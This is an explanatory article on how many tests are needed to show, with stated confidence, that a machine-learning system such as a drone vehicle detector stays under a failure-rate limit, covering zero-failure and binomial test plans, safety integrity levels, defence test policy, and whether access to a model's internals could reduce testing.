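# How many tests a machine-learning system needs, and how knowledge of the model lowers the number

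## What a number of tests can show, and why knowledge might lower it

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from example data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that someone wrote down. Nobody can work out in advance what such a system will do with every possible input, so the people who must decide whether to use it test it on inputs for which they know the right answer and count the mistakes. Because the possible inputs are practically endless, a limited number of tests can support only a statistical claim that the system fails no more often than some limit, with some stated confidence. Each test costs money, because it may need a flight, a vehicle on the ground and a person to check the answer. Testers therefore want to know how many tests such a claim requires, and whether knowing more about the system would let them run fewer.

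For example, a drone might carry a vehicle detector, a neural network that draws a box round each vehicle it finds in the drone's footage of the ground. The buyer will accept a detector that misses at most 5% of vehicles, and wants 95% confidence that this one meets that limit. The simplest plan is to run 59 independent tests and reject the detector if it misses the vehicle in any of them. A detector that misses exactly 5% of vehicles would pass all 59 tests slightly less than 5% of the time, and a worse one would pass less often.

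The 5% is a limit on the **failure probability**, the chance that the system fails on one input drawn from its intended use. For this detector, a failure is a missed vehicle; false alarms would need a separate limit. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) defines the failure probability exactly for ordinary software. In its model, each possible input either makes the program fail or does not, and each has some probability of occurring in use. These probabilities make up the **operational profile**, and the failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of the inputs that cause failure.

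A detector therefore has a failure probability only for a particular use. Suppose it misses 2% of vehicles on clear days, 6% at dusk and 20% in snow. If 70% of the vehicles appear on clear days, 20% at dusk and 10% in snow, it misses 4.6% overall and is within the limit. In a place where those shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, the same detector misses 6.8%. In practice nobody has the full profile. Frankl and colleagues concede that a point-by-point version is often impossible to obtain and that even a crude approximation takes considerable work.

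The **confidence level** is one minus the largest chance that the test procedure passes a system whose failure probability exceeds the limit. It describes the procedure, but is easy to misread as the probability that a particular detector is within the limit. If a workshop made only detectors with a 6% miss rate, about 2.6% of them would still pass all 59 tests. Each of those would be reported with 95% confidence, even though all of them exceed the limit. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, raise much the same objection to confidence levels for software. They argue that two programs can have the same confidence level even though a reasonable person would trust them very differently.

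Finally, the 59 tests must be **independent tests**. Their outcomes must be statistically independent of one another, and no test input may have been used to build the model. Fifty-nine successive frames of one lorry crossing one field are closer to one test than to 59. Images from the training set are also unsuitable, since the network may do well on them and badly on everything else.

### Finding faults and supporting a number

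Much testing has a different purpose. Frankl and colleagues distinguish "debug testing", in which the tester looks for failures in order to remove them, from "operational testing", in which the tester draws inputs at random from the operational profile and sees whether failures appear. A debug tester who suspects that the detector misses white vans against snow will film that scene, whereas an operational tester will film it only as often as the drone would encounter it.

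A debug tester's hunch can help a great deal in finding a known kind of weakness. Suppose white vans in snow make up 1% of the vehicles in use, the detector always misses them, and one in five of the debug tester's scenes contains one. Ten of the tester's scenes will expose the weakness with a probability of 89%, compared with just under 10% for ten scenes drawn from the operational profile. In the simplest case analysed by Frankl and colleagues, with a single weakness and equal effort, debug testing leaves the more reliable program whenever its tests hit the weakness more often than ordinary use does. With several weaknesses the result can reverse, because a debug tester may use every test on failures that hardly ever occur in the field.

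Debug testing cannot give a failure rate. Unless the tester samples inputs from the profile, the share of failures in the test need not be related to the share in use. Two misses in ten snow scenes do not imply a 20% miss rate. Similarly, 59 successes on hand-picked scenes do not give 95% confidence, however hard the scenes looked, because the tester may have been wrong about which scenes the network is likely to fail on.

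Repairs can also raise the number of tests needed. Bertolino and Strigini describe the usual rule for software that must be highly reliable, which is that developers fix any fault a test exposes and then restart testing from scratch, because nobody can be sure that an individual fix improved the program. This rule seems to apply even more strongly to neural networks. Frankl and colleagues assume for simplicity that each fix removes one group of failures and adds none, but retraining a network can change its answers on inputs that nobody had complained about. If a detector misses a vehicle on test 40 and is retrained, the count restarts at zero, and the tests need new images if the developers used the old ones for retraining.

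One viewpoint in *Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework* (Lanus, Meno and Freeman, 2025) is that AI is currently tested to fix engineering issues, not to validate systems before deployment. If so, a developer may have thousands of test results, few of which could count towards the 59.

### The ladder of access

The proposal that knowledge of the model might reduce the number of tests needed comes from American defence purchasing, where one organisation builds the system and another tests it. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) reports that, as a result, the company has the training and test data, and the Department of Defense may have no right to see them. The department's testers therefore tend to work from outside, presenting sample inputs and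 comparing the outputs with what they expected.

In *Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems* (T&E is test and evaluation), Freeman and Wach (2023) hypothesize that testers would need fewer samples to reach an acceptable degree of assurance if they had the model itself. The number would fall further if they also had the algorithms and data that produced the model, and further again with system models and other products of the engineering process. If so, a buyer could weigh the price of rights to this material against the cost of the tests it would save.

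The hypothesis amounts to a ladder with four rungs.

| Level of access | What the tester can see | On the drone detector |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | Inputs and outputs only | Video goes in, boxes round vehicles come out |
| Model access | Also the weights and the internal activations | The numbers inside the network as it processes each frame |
| Training access | Also the training data and the learning procedure | Which vehicles, seasons and camera angles the network learned from, and how |
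| Design artefacts | Also requirements, system models, simulations, prototypes and earlier test records | The intended altitude and camera, simulated flights, results from a cheaper trial drone |

People do not always gain knowledge of a system in the order of the ladder's rungs. A buyer often writes the requirements, and may own a simulator, without seeing the model's weights. Freeman and Wach also use the picture of an onion, whose layers run inward from knowledge of the mission, through the functional architecture and the "cognitive functions" of the learning component, to the physical system. Some design artefacts on the ladder's top rung, such as a description of the mission, belong to the onion's outer layers.

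A tester can also have access to a system's training data without knowing what it contains. Seif and colleagues classify tests as black-box, grey-box or white-box by how much of the system's interior the tester can inspect, and they apply these labels to two detectors from the same line of research. They called one a white box because they had trained it on their own data and knew its size, shape and parameters. The other came already trained on COCO, a public collection of more than 200,000 labelled images. They classed it as a grey box because they had no time to view all the images, although anyone may look at them. On this evidence, a contract that grants access to training data may give a tester less knowledge than it appears to.

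### What the project did

The hypothesis was part of a small exploratory project. *Incubator Report* (Beling, Freeman and Panchal, 2022) lists Peter Beling of Virginia Tech as principal investigator, and Laura Freeman of Virginia Tech and Jitesh Panchal of Purdue University as co-investigators. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center (AIRC), a university partnership sponsored by the Department of Defense, uses "incubator" for awards that provide seed funding to begin developing new ideas, pilots and applied experiments (*Inaugural AIRC Incubator Awards*, 2021).

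A drone is a natural example here because the team chose one that detects, classifies and tracks objects. The 5% and the 95% are illustrative figures, not the team's. The project slides, *Bayesian-methods for Test & Evaluation of Learning-Based Systems* (2022), assigned the simulation and drone work to Purdue and the statistical model to Virginia Tech. They include the question of how much access the government needs to training data, algorithms, hardware and software, and in what detail.

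The researchers developed a theory, drawn from systems engineering, of when two systems or missions are equivalent enough for tests on one to bear on the other. They ran two pilot scenarios with YOLOv3, a 2018 object detector that later versions have surpassed. One tracked football players, with the two teams standing for friends and enemies, and the other tracked vehicles, with small ones as friends and large ones as enemies. They also proposed a Bayesian scheme for applying results from simulations and cheap prototypes to the fielded drone.

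None of this tested the hypothesis. The pilots varied the quality of the picture and the setting. A test of the hypothesis would have to vary what the tester knows and count the tests needed at each level of knowledge. Wach, Krometis and colleagues (2022), in *Pairing Bayesian Methods and Systems Theory to Enable Test and Evaluation*, leave the balance between testing and the cost of data rights to future research and call their data set small. Freeman and Wach also list future work, including deliberately varying the tester's knowledge to find the least testing that is adequate.

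Follow-up work has mainly studied the choice of test environments rather than knowledge of the model. Freeman led a larger programme for the Pentagon's operational test office, and its summary, *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), includes a study of how test environments of differing realism could together build a body of evidence. In *Multi-Fidelity Testing and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, Seif, Yang and colleagues (2024) switched to the newer YOLOv8 and reported savings from choosing well among simulations. Their slides still list how much access the government needs, and what it should pay, as driving questions. The team conjectured the ordering of the rungs and did not measure it.

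More access to the model cannot raise the number of tests that the guarantee requires, because a tester can always ignore the access and run the same 59 tests. Experiments could show whether access lowers the number, by how much, and whether access to the weights saves more tests than, say, a good record of earlier trials.

### Why knowledge could help

The 59 tests must be enough whichever detector is inside the box. A few tests are enough to exclude very bad detectors. One that misses half of all vehicles, for example, has only a 3% chance of passing five tests. Most of the 59 tests are needed to exclude detectors that are only slightly worse than the limit, because those are the hardest to distinguish from acceptable ones. If the tester could rule them out by some other means, most of the tests would be unnecessary.

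Voas and co-authors proposed an argument of this kind for ordinary software, and Bertolino and Strigini examine it. Suppose a tester knows that any fault would make the program fail on at least a fraction *h* of inputs. A faulty program then passes *T* independent tests with a probability of at most (1 − *h*)^*T*, so *T* passes give a confidence of 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T* that the program has no fault. Because the tester already knows that the failure rate can't lie between zero and *h*, the tests only need to detect programs that fail at a rate of *h* or more.

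Every vehicle detector misses some vehicles, so the argument must be adjusted for the drone. Suppose the tester knows, from the design and from earlier trials, that the detector either works as intended and misses 1% of vehicles, or has the wrong settings in a processing stage and misses at least 20%. Fourteen passes in a row are now enough, because a detector with the wrong settings would achieve that at most 4.4% of the time. The buyer still gets 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, with about a quarter of the tests.

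The 14 tests can replace the original 59 only if the detector's miss rate cannot lie between 1% and 20%. If that assumption is wrong and the detector misses 8%, it has a 31% chance of passing the 14 tests, against 0.7% for the 59. Bertolino and Strigini doubt that testers can easily establish *h*. One method is to plant artificial faults in a program and see how often they cause failures, but in complex software the planted faults may not resemble the real ones. Very good software, where the argument would be most useful, may have no observed faults to learn from. The same worry applies to learned systems, whose developers may have no list of the ways training can go wrong.

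Knowledge of the model's interior could also make each test more informative. Bertolino and Strigini point out that a program can go wrong internally and still produce the right output, so a checker that watches the internal state can catch faults that don't show in the output. If one internal error in five leads to a visible failure, and the checker catches four internal errors in five, each test is four times as likely to reveal the fault. They add that the hard part is choosing which variables to watch and specifying what values they should take. They were writing about programs whose variables have an intended meaning. A neural network's activations have no specified meaning, so the tester would first have to find out which activation patterns occur when the model misses a vehicle.

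What a tester learns can also be a reason to run more tests. A tester who finds no images of snow in the detector's training set will probably want more winter flights than before.

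## Choosing the failure rate and the confidence to be shown

The drone's buyer arrived at 59 tests by choosing a 5% limit on misses and 95% confidence. The limit affects the number of tests far more than the confidence does. Under a **zero-failure test**, a plan that the system passes only if no test fails, lowering the limit to 1% at the same confidence raises the number from 59 to 299. Keeping the limit at 5% and raising the confidence to 99% takes only 90 tests.

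The limit should depend on the harm a missed vehicle does, and the confidence should depend on what a mistaken purchase would cost. Many standards also use an **assurance level**, a named grade such as "Level A" or "SIL 3". Depending on the standard, the grade may refer to a failure rate, the care developers must take, or how closely an outsider has examined the system. A tester can calculate the number of tests needed only from a grade that refers to a failure rate.

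### From the mission to the failure rate

American defence programmes often start from what a mission needs. *Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), gives the example of a howitzer that must have a 75% probability of completing an 18-hour mission without failure. If failures occur at a constant rate, the probability of at least one in *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/θ), where θ is the mean time between failures. This probability is 25% when θ = 62.5 hours and *t* = 18 hours, so the buyer could instead demand a mean time between failures of 62.5 hours. Single-use items have a simpler requirement, such as a fuse that must ignite with a probability above 90%. The detector's limit has this form because the detector either finds a vehicle or misses it.

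The same reasoning can set a limit on the drone's miss rate. Suppose it must find all ten vehicles in a convoy. If misses are independent, a detector that misses 5% of vehicles finds all ten only 60% of the time. A commander who wants to find all ten 90% of the time needs a miss rate of about 1.05%, which raises the zero-failure test from 59 tests to 285. Misses tend to cluster, because the fog that hides one lorry also hides the next, so a detector with a 5% miss rate would find all ten more than 60% of the time.

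DOT&E warns that converting a success probability into a mean time between failures can expose needlessly strict requirements. A 99% probability of completing a two-hour flight corresponds to a mean time of 199 hours, and DOT&E calls a 200-hour requirement unreasonable for a bomb that will never spend more than 50 hours in the air. The comparison is weak evidence that the requirement is too strict, because a mean time of 199 hours is equivalent to one failure in 100 two-hour flights, which an air force may have good reason to want. It is more useful to ask whether the mission needs 99%, since at 95% the mean time falls to 39 hours.

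A system can also meet a single overall limit while failing dangerously often in one condition. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a reliability requirement is typically an average over the environments the system will operate in, and the common practice of reporting only pooled results serves decision makers badly. In the earlier example, the detector missed 4.6% of vehicles overall but 20% of those in snow. The buyer can set a separate limit for snow, but showing that the detector meets it takes a separate set of tests. Setting a 5% limit for each of three conditions would raise the number of tests from 59 to 177.

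### The risk of a wrong verdict

Reliability engineers describe a test plan by two risks. The consumer's risk, which equals one minus the confidence level, is the probability that a system outside the limit passes. The producer's risk is the probability that a good system fails the test. *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, a chapter of a British manual on defence reliability, points out that reducing both risks to zero would require an infinitely long test.

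Neither the failure rate nor the confidence has an official figure. DOT&E has no default criteria for acceptable test risks and expects each programme to justify its own, although its worked table uses a 10% consumer's risk. Roltsch (2025) reports in *Information Technology (IT) System Reliability and Availability Testing* that testers often set the consumer's risk at 20%, as a compromise with cost, and the producer's risk at about the same level. The drone's 95% confidence is strict by comparison. With a 5% limit on the failure rate, 80% confidence would take 32 tests and 90% would take 45.

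A buyer can decide whether higher confidence is worth the cost of the extra tests. Suppose each test costs $2,000, and the buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that the detector's failure rate is just over the limit. Moving from 80% to 95% confidence adds 27 tests, or $54,000, and lowers the chance of buying an unacceptable detector from about 6% to about 1.5%. The extra tests are worth their cost if a mistaken purchase would cost more than about $1.2 million. This calculation leaves out the good detectors that the longer test would also reject.

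Those rejections can be frequent. A detector that misses only 1% of vehicles, a fifth of the limit, has a 45% chance of failing the 59-test plan. To have a 95% chance of passing, the developer would need a miss rate below 0.09%. Roltsch therefore measures the producer's risk against an "objective" requirement, the performance the buyer wants, and the consumer's risk against a lower "threshold", the least the buyer will accept. Plans that allow some failures pass good systems more often but take longer. In DOT&E's table, a conventional plan with a 10% consumer's risk and one permitted failure takes 7,780 miles and has a 58% producer's risk. Permitting five failures lengthens the test to 18,550 miles and lowers the producer's risk to 32%.

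These figures are customary and not binding. The guidance comes from an older edition of a guidebook. The Department of Defense cancelled the guidebook's last version in December 2024, when it issued *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024).

### The Pentagon's risk-based level of test

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's manual for operational testing of AI, requires test planners to carry out a "risk-based level of test" assessment and a mission-based risk assessment, and to use them to decide how much testing to do. It contains no numerical failure rate or confidence level.

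The parent policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), defines the first of these as an assessment of how much independent testing is needed for a defensible focus and scope, given the purchasing decision and the relevant test data and simulation results already available. A detector that only suggests where an analyst should look would presumably need less independent testing than one that directs a weapon. The definition also allows existing evidence to reduce new testing, but gives no rule for how much. Elsewhere the instruction requires "scientific rigor", which it defines as including "a predetermined level of confidence". Programmes must therefore set a confidence level before they test, but no particular level is prescribed.

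Before the AI manual, DOT&E's *Guidelines for Operational Test and Evaluation of Information and Business Systems* (2010) already told testers to document the risk and mission impact of each capability and to choose the level of testing accordingly. *DoD Manual 5000.96* (2024) replaced those guidelines for software and kept the risk-based levels.

Test strategies under the AI manual must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and each programme's requirements set the values. Recall is the share of real vehicles that the detector finds, so a 5% limit on misses is the same as a 95% minimum on recall. A requirement for "95%" can mean a recall of 95%, a confidence of 95%, or both. A detector that misses one of 20 test vehicles has 95% recall in that test, but its true miss rate could easily be 15%.

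The manual covers machine learning with a focus on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. It calls this the most mature area for operational testing. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, as well as generative AI and "other advanced types of AI", but says it will be updated when test procedures for these mature. The manual would therefore cover a vehicle detector trained on labelled images, but not a language model that turned its detections into a written report for the commander.

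That update had not appeared by the summer of 2026. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), includes changes to other manuals from July 2026 but records none to the AI manual, which is still dated 9 December 2024.

The operational test office, which wrote the manual, has shrunk. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a May 2025 order to the office to drop functions that the law does not require and to cut civilian staff. A November 2025 memorandum called for less test oversight and simpler test requirements. Such cuts matter more under a policy without fixed numbers, because such a policy depends on experienced people to judge whether each programme's numbers are reasonable.

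Britain's counterpart is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. The ministry describes the first part as the principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists five principles that military AI must follow, including reliability, and mentions guidance on governance, quality, safety, security and assurance. The second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not publicly available, according to the *Supporting Resources* page of a tool developed with the ministry's research laboratory. A principle of reliability does not set a failure rate, so a project team still has to derive one from the mission.

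### Safety integrity levels

Safety engineers derive the rate more systematically. They estimate how often a dangerous situation will arise and decide how often they can tolerate an accident. Dividing the tolerable accident rate by the rate of dangerous situations gives the failure rate they can allow the protective system. Suppose the drone uses its detector to avoid landing on vehicles, and a vehicle is in the landing area on one landing in 50. If the operator can tolerate one collision per 1,000 landings, the detector may miss one vehicle in 20, which is the 5% limit. Tolerating only one collision per 100,000 landings lowers the limit to 0.05% and increases the zero-failure test to 5,990 tests.

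IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, groups such limits into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For protective functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown valve, each level is a range of average failure probabilities per demand. The table shows how many tests a system must pass without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its failure probability is below the upper end of each range.

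| Safety integrity level | Failure probability per demand | Tests without failure to show the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 29,956 |

Each step up the scale multiplies the number of tests by about ten. A 5% miss rate falls within the range for SIL 1, but it does not make the detector a SIL 1 system, because the level applies to a complete safety function, including the camera, the flight controls and any person who can intervene. A detector that runs continuously would also come under a separate scale, based on dangerous failures per hour.

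To establish a SIL, engineers normally calculate the hardware's failure probability from data on how often its components break, rather than run these tests. Software does not wear out, and its failures come from design mistakes, so for software the standard recommends stricter development and checking techniques at each higher level. The SIL of a piece of software therefore indicates which techniques its developers should have used. A SIL is a target failure rate only for the function as a whole, and nobody may ever have measured that rate.

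### Levels that prescribe a process

Aviation separates the two ideas more openly. DO-178C, the 2011 standard for aircraft software, has five levels, from A, where a software failure could cause the loss of the aircraft, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet, 71 at Level A and 26 at Level D, and how many of those need an independent check. At Level A, for example, the tests must show that each condition in a program decision can affect the decision's outcome by itself. The standard does not attach a failure rate to any level.

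This approach assumes that careful work on requirements, code and tests leaves few mistakes behind. It works poorly for a neural network, because the mistakes that matter are in the training data and the learned weights. The network performs almost the same sequence of arithmetic on every image, so a handful of images may exercise nearly every line of its code without showing how it handles vehicles in snow.

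The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has therefore developed guidance on "learning assurance", which extends the process-based approach to collecting data, training the model and checking the result. Its 2024 concept paper classifies applications partly by how people and machines divide the work: Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work with a person as a team. These levels describe the AI's role and, again, are not failure rates. In the same paper, however, the agency asks developers for quantified bounds on how well a model's performance carries over to new data, which reintroduces a statistical claim into a process-based scheme.

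A developer could follow every step of such a process and still produce a detector that misses 8% of vehicles, and a careless developer's detector could pass 59 well-chosen tests. The process record is useful to a statistician mainly as a reason to believe, before testing, that a high miss rate is unlikely. How much weight it should get depends on how often similar processes have produced good detectors, and there is only a short history of this for neural networks.

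### Failure rates too low to test

Process-based levels exist largely because testing could not show the failure rates that the safest systems need. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once per billion flight hours. With a constant failure rate λ, the probability of *t* hours without failure is e^(−λ*t*), which falls to 5% when *t* is about 3/λ. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one per billion hours would therefore take about three billion hours without failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to complete them.

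In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One way is to run several independently written programs side by side and multiply their failure probabilities. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together once in ten billion hours if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can assume independence, because different programmers may make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. They also argued that showing independence by experiment is as hard as the original task.

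If the first program fails once per 100,000 hours, then keeping joint failures below one per billion hours means the second may fail on at most one in 10,000 of those occasions. Showing that with 95% confidence takes almost 30,000 failures of the first program without a joint failure, and collecting them would take about three billion hours. The same objection applies to a drone with two neural networks, especially if both learned from the same images.

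Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued that an observer who starts with no strong opinion about the failure rate and then sees a system work for *t* hours without failure should give it only about even odds of working for another *t* hours. A thousand such hours therefore justify little confidence that the system will run for the next million without failing. To be much more confident, the observer must have had strong grounds for confidence before the test began.

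Littlewood and Strigini considered possible sources of such grounds, including good development practice, experience with similar products, redundant designs and mathematical proof. They accepted that all of these help, but doubted that any could justify a claim so far beyond what testing supports. After 100,000 hours without failure, the other evidence would still have to make up a factor of about 30,000. This limits how much testing knowledge of a model can replace. Fairly modest knowledge is enough to cut the drone's 59 tests to 20, but replacing almost all of three billion hours requires near certainty about how the system can fail.

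Road vehicles lie between the two cases. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving round the clock at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. The required distance does not depend on how good the cars are, but new software can lengthen the testing if the developers cannot show that earlier miles still count.

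In the same report, the required mileage depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Injuries reported to the police are far more common than deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles, so a fleet needs to drive only about 3.9 million miles without one. Testers can often do much less testing by measuring a more frequent, less serious event, provided that its rate rises and falls with the rate of the serious one. It may not, since a car could avoid most minor collisions and still fail to recognise the rare situation that kills someone.

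### Assurance levels for frontier AI

The most capable general-purpose models often have no agreed list of uses, and so no operational profile over which to define a failure rate. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a different kind of grade in *Frontier AI Auditing*, with four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). The levels run from audits of limited duration to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. At higher levels, auditors see more of the company's non-public information and have to take less on trust.

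These levels resemble the ladder of access more than the SILs. A higher level gives outsiders better reason to believe the auditors' findings, whatever they are. If the drone's maker allowed an audit at the highest level, the auditors might find excellent evidence that the detector misses one vehicle in five.

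## Calculating the number of tests when the model is a black box

A tester with black-box access can submit images to the detector and count the vehicles it misses. The calculations in this section use only that count. They also assume that the tests are independent. This assumption matters a great deal, because *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found that a language model's score on 100 maths problems varied more than three times as much when the problems came from 10 templates as when they came from 100.

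### The zero-failure formula

Let *R* be the lowest reliability the buyer will accept, which is one minus the limit on the failure probability, and let *C* be the confidence level. For the drone, both are 95%. A detector with a reliability of exactly *R* passes one test with probability *R* and passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability *R*^*n*. A worse detector does so less often. The buyer wants an unacceptable detector to pass with a probability of at most 1 − *C*, so *n* must be large enough that *R*^*n* ≤ 1 − *C*. Taking natural logarithms of both sides, and reversing the inequality because ln *R* is negative, gives

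*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*).

For the drone this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4, which rounds up to 59 tests. Quality engineers call the formula the success run theorem, and Jose (2023) describes it as one of the most common justifications for sample sizes in pass-or-fail testing.

| Lowest acceptable reliability | Confidence | Tests without failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 8 |
| 90% | 80% | 16 |
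| 90% | 90% | 22 |
| 95% | 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 |

Halving the permitted failure rate roughly doubles the number of tests, whereas halving the risk of wrongly accepting a system only adds a fixed number. If the permitted failure rate is 5%, cutting that risk from 10% to 5% adds 13 or 14 tests, and so does cutting it from 1% to 0.5%.

The number of tests does not depend on the size of the network or the number of images it could encounter, so a detector with a thousand weights and one with a billion both need 59 tests.

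### The rule of three

The formula can also be rearranged to give the upper confidence limit on the failure probability after *n* tests without a failure, which is 1 − (1 − *C*)^(1/*n*). At 95% confidence this is about 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who report no complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but cannot rule out a rate of 2%.

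The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 3/n after n tests without a failure. Eypasch and colleagues restrict it to more than 30 cases. After 59 tests the rule gives 5.1%, close to the exact bound of 4.95%, but after ten it gives 30%, when the exact bound is 26%. For 90% confidence the 3 becomes 2.3, and for 99% it becomes 4.6.

Statistical software can give a different answer because it often reports a two-sided interval by default. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper end is a 97.5% limit. After 59 clean tests, that limit is 6.1%, and the detector appears to have failed. A buyer who only cares whether the miss rate is too high should ask for a one-sided 95% limit, which is the same as the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval. Using the two-sided 95% interval would raise the number of tests to 72.

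### Plans that allow some misses

To allow up to *k* misses, the tester needs the probability that a detector whose failure probability is exactly the limit, *p*, would miss *k* or fewer times in *n* tests. The probability of exactly *i* misses is C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*i*), where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* tests fail. The tester adds these terms from *i* = 0 to *k* and finds the smallest *n* for which the sum is at most 1 − *C*. When *k* = 0, this reduces to the zero-failure formula. ReliaSoft's *Using the Cumulative Binomial Equation for Reliability Demonstration Test Design* describes this method as one of the most common ways to design such tests.

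Showing 90% reliability with 90% confidence takes 22 tests if no failures are allowed and 38 if one is. The number of tests for the drone rises from 59 to 93 if one miss is allowed, to 124 if two are and to 153 if three are.

The same sum gives an upper confidence limit on the failure probability after testing, by a method that C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson proposed in 1934. If *k* of *n* tests are misses, the limit is the failure probability at which *k* or fewer misses would occur with probability 1 − *C*. At 95% confidence, one miss in 93 tests gives a limit just under 5%, and one miss in 59 gives 7.8%.

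*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to decide whether to accept control software that arrives as a sealed program or a remote service. It calculates how many trials a tester needs to show with 90% confidence that the software fails at most 5% of the time: 45 if the plan allows no failures, 306 if it allows ten and 2,275 if it allows a hundred. In the longest of these plans, the software can fail 4.4% of its trials and still pass.

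### The developer's risk

The extra tests mainly benefit the developer. Under the 22-test plan for 90% reliability, a detector with 95% reliability, which fails half as often as the limit allows, passes only 32% of the time. One with 99% reliability passes 80% of the time. If the plan allows one miss in 38 tests, those figures rise to 43% and 94%.

The next table does the same for the drone. A detector that misses 5% of vehicles has at most a 5% chance of passing each plan, so all four plans protect the buyer equally well.

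| Misses allowed | Tests | Chance of passing with a 1% miss rate | Chance of passing with a 2% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% | 63% |

Engineers draw these figures as an operating characteristic curve, which plots the chance of passing against the true failure rate. The curve slopes downward, and more tests make it steeper. A perfect plan's curve would drop vertically at the limit, because every system below the limit would pass and every system above it would fail.

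The curve shows how many images it takes to distinguish a good detector from a bad one. *Reliability Demonstration Plans* calls the ratio between the two performance levels the discrimination ratio and says that practical plans usually set it between 1.5 and 3, often at 2. If the bad detector misses 5%, the good one misses 2.5% and each side accepts a 10% risk, the test takes roughly 350 images. If the good one misses only 1%, it takes 105. Developers can therefore shorten the test by building a much better detector than the buyer asked for. The zero-failure plan suits a developer whose detector is far better than required, or a buyer who can easily switch suppliers when a good detector fails the test.

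The number of tests grows quickly as the true error rate approaches the maximum allowed. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labelled examples a system needs for an 80% chance of earning a certificate that at most 10% of its answers are wrong. A system with a true error rate of 5% needs 179. In a harder version with fifty certificates at once, raising the true error rate from 5% to 9% increases the number for each certificate from 450 to 13,407. Nobody knows the true rate before the test, so a developer should estimate it from private trials before agreeing to a test plan.

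### Stopping early

A tester can always stop once the verdict is certain, without changing the risk of passing a bad detector or failing a good one. In the 59-test plan, a detector fails at its first miss, so one that misses 20% of vehicles will need only five tests on average.

Extending the test after a bad result raises the chance that an inadequate system passes. Suppose the detector misses one vehicle in 59, and the tester adds 34 tests because the table allows one miss in 93. A detector with a 5% miss rate can now pass at either stage, so its overall chance of passing is 7.5% instead of 5%. If the tester would also extend to 124 tests and allow two misses, the chance is 9.3%. Accendo Reliability also warns against lowering the stated confidence after a failure so that the test passes.

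*CORE-RL* suggests starting with a few trials and adding more only while certification still looks feasible. A tester who did that with ordinary Clopper-Pearson limits, and stopped as soon as one fell below 5%, would pass too many bad systems. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the zero-failure limit to a tool for spotting AI-written text, notes that a tester who lets the results decide when to stop needs a sequential procedure. In simulations for *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), which compares robot control policies, repeatedly applying a standard fixed-size test as results arrived produced more errors than the test is designed to allow.

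Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets the tester decide after every result whether to stop. The tester chooses two failure rates to tell apart, such as 1% for a good detector and 5% for a bad one, and keeps a running score of how many times more likely the results are at the bad rate than at the good rate. The score starts at 1. Each miss multiplies it by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and each vehicle found multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The tester accepts the detector if the score falls low enough and rejects it if the score rises high enough.

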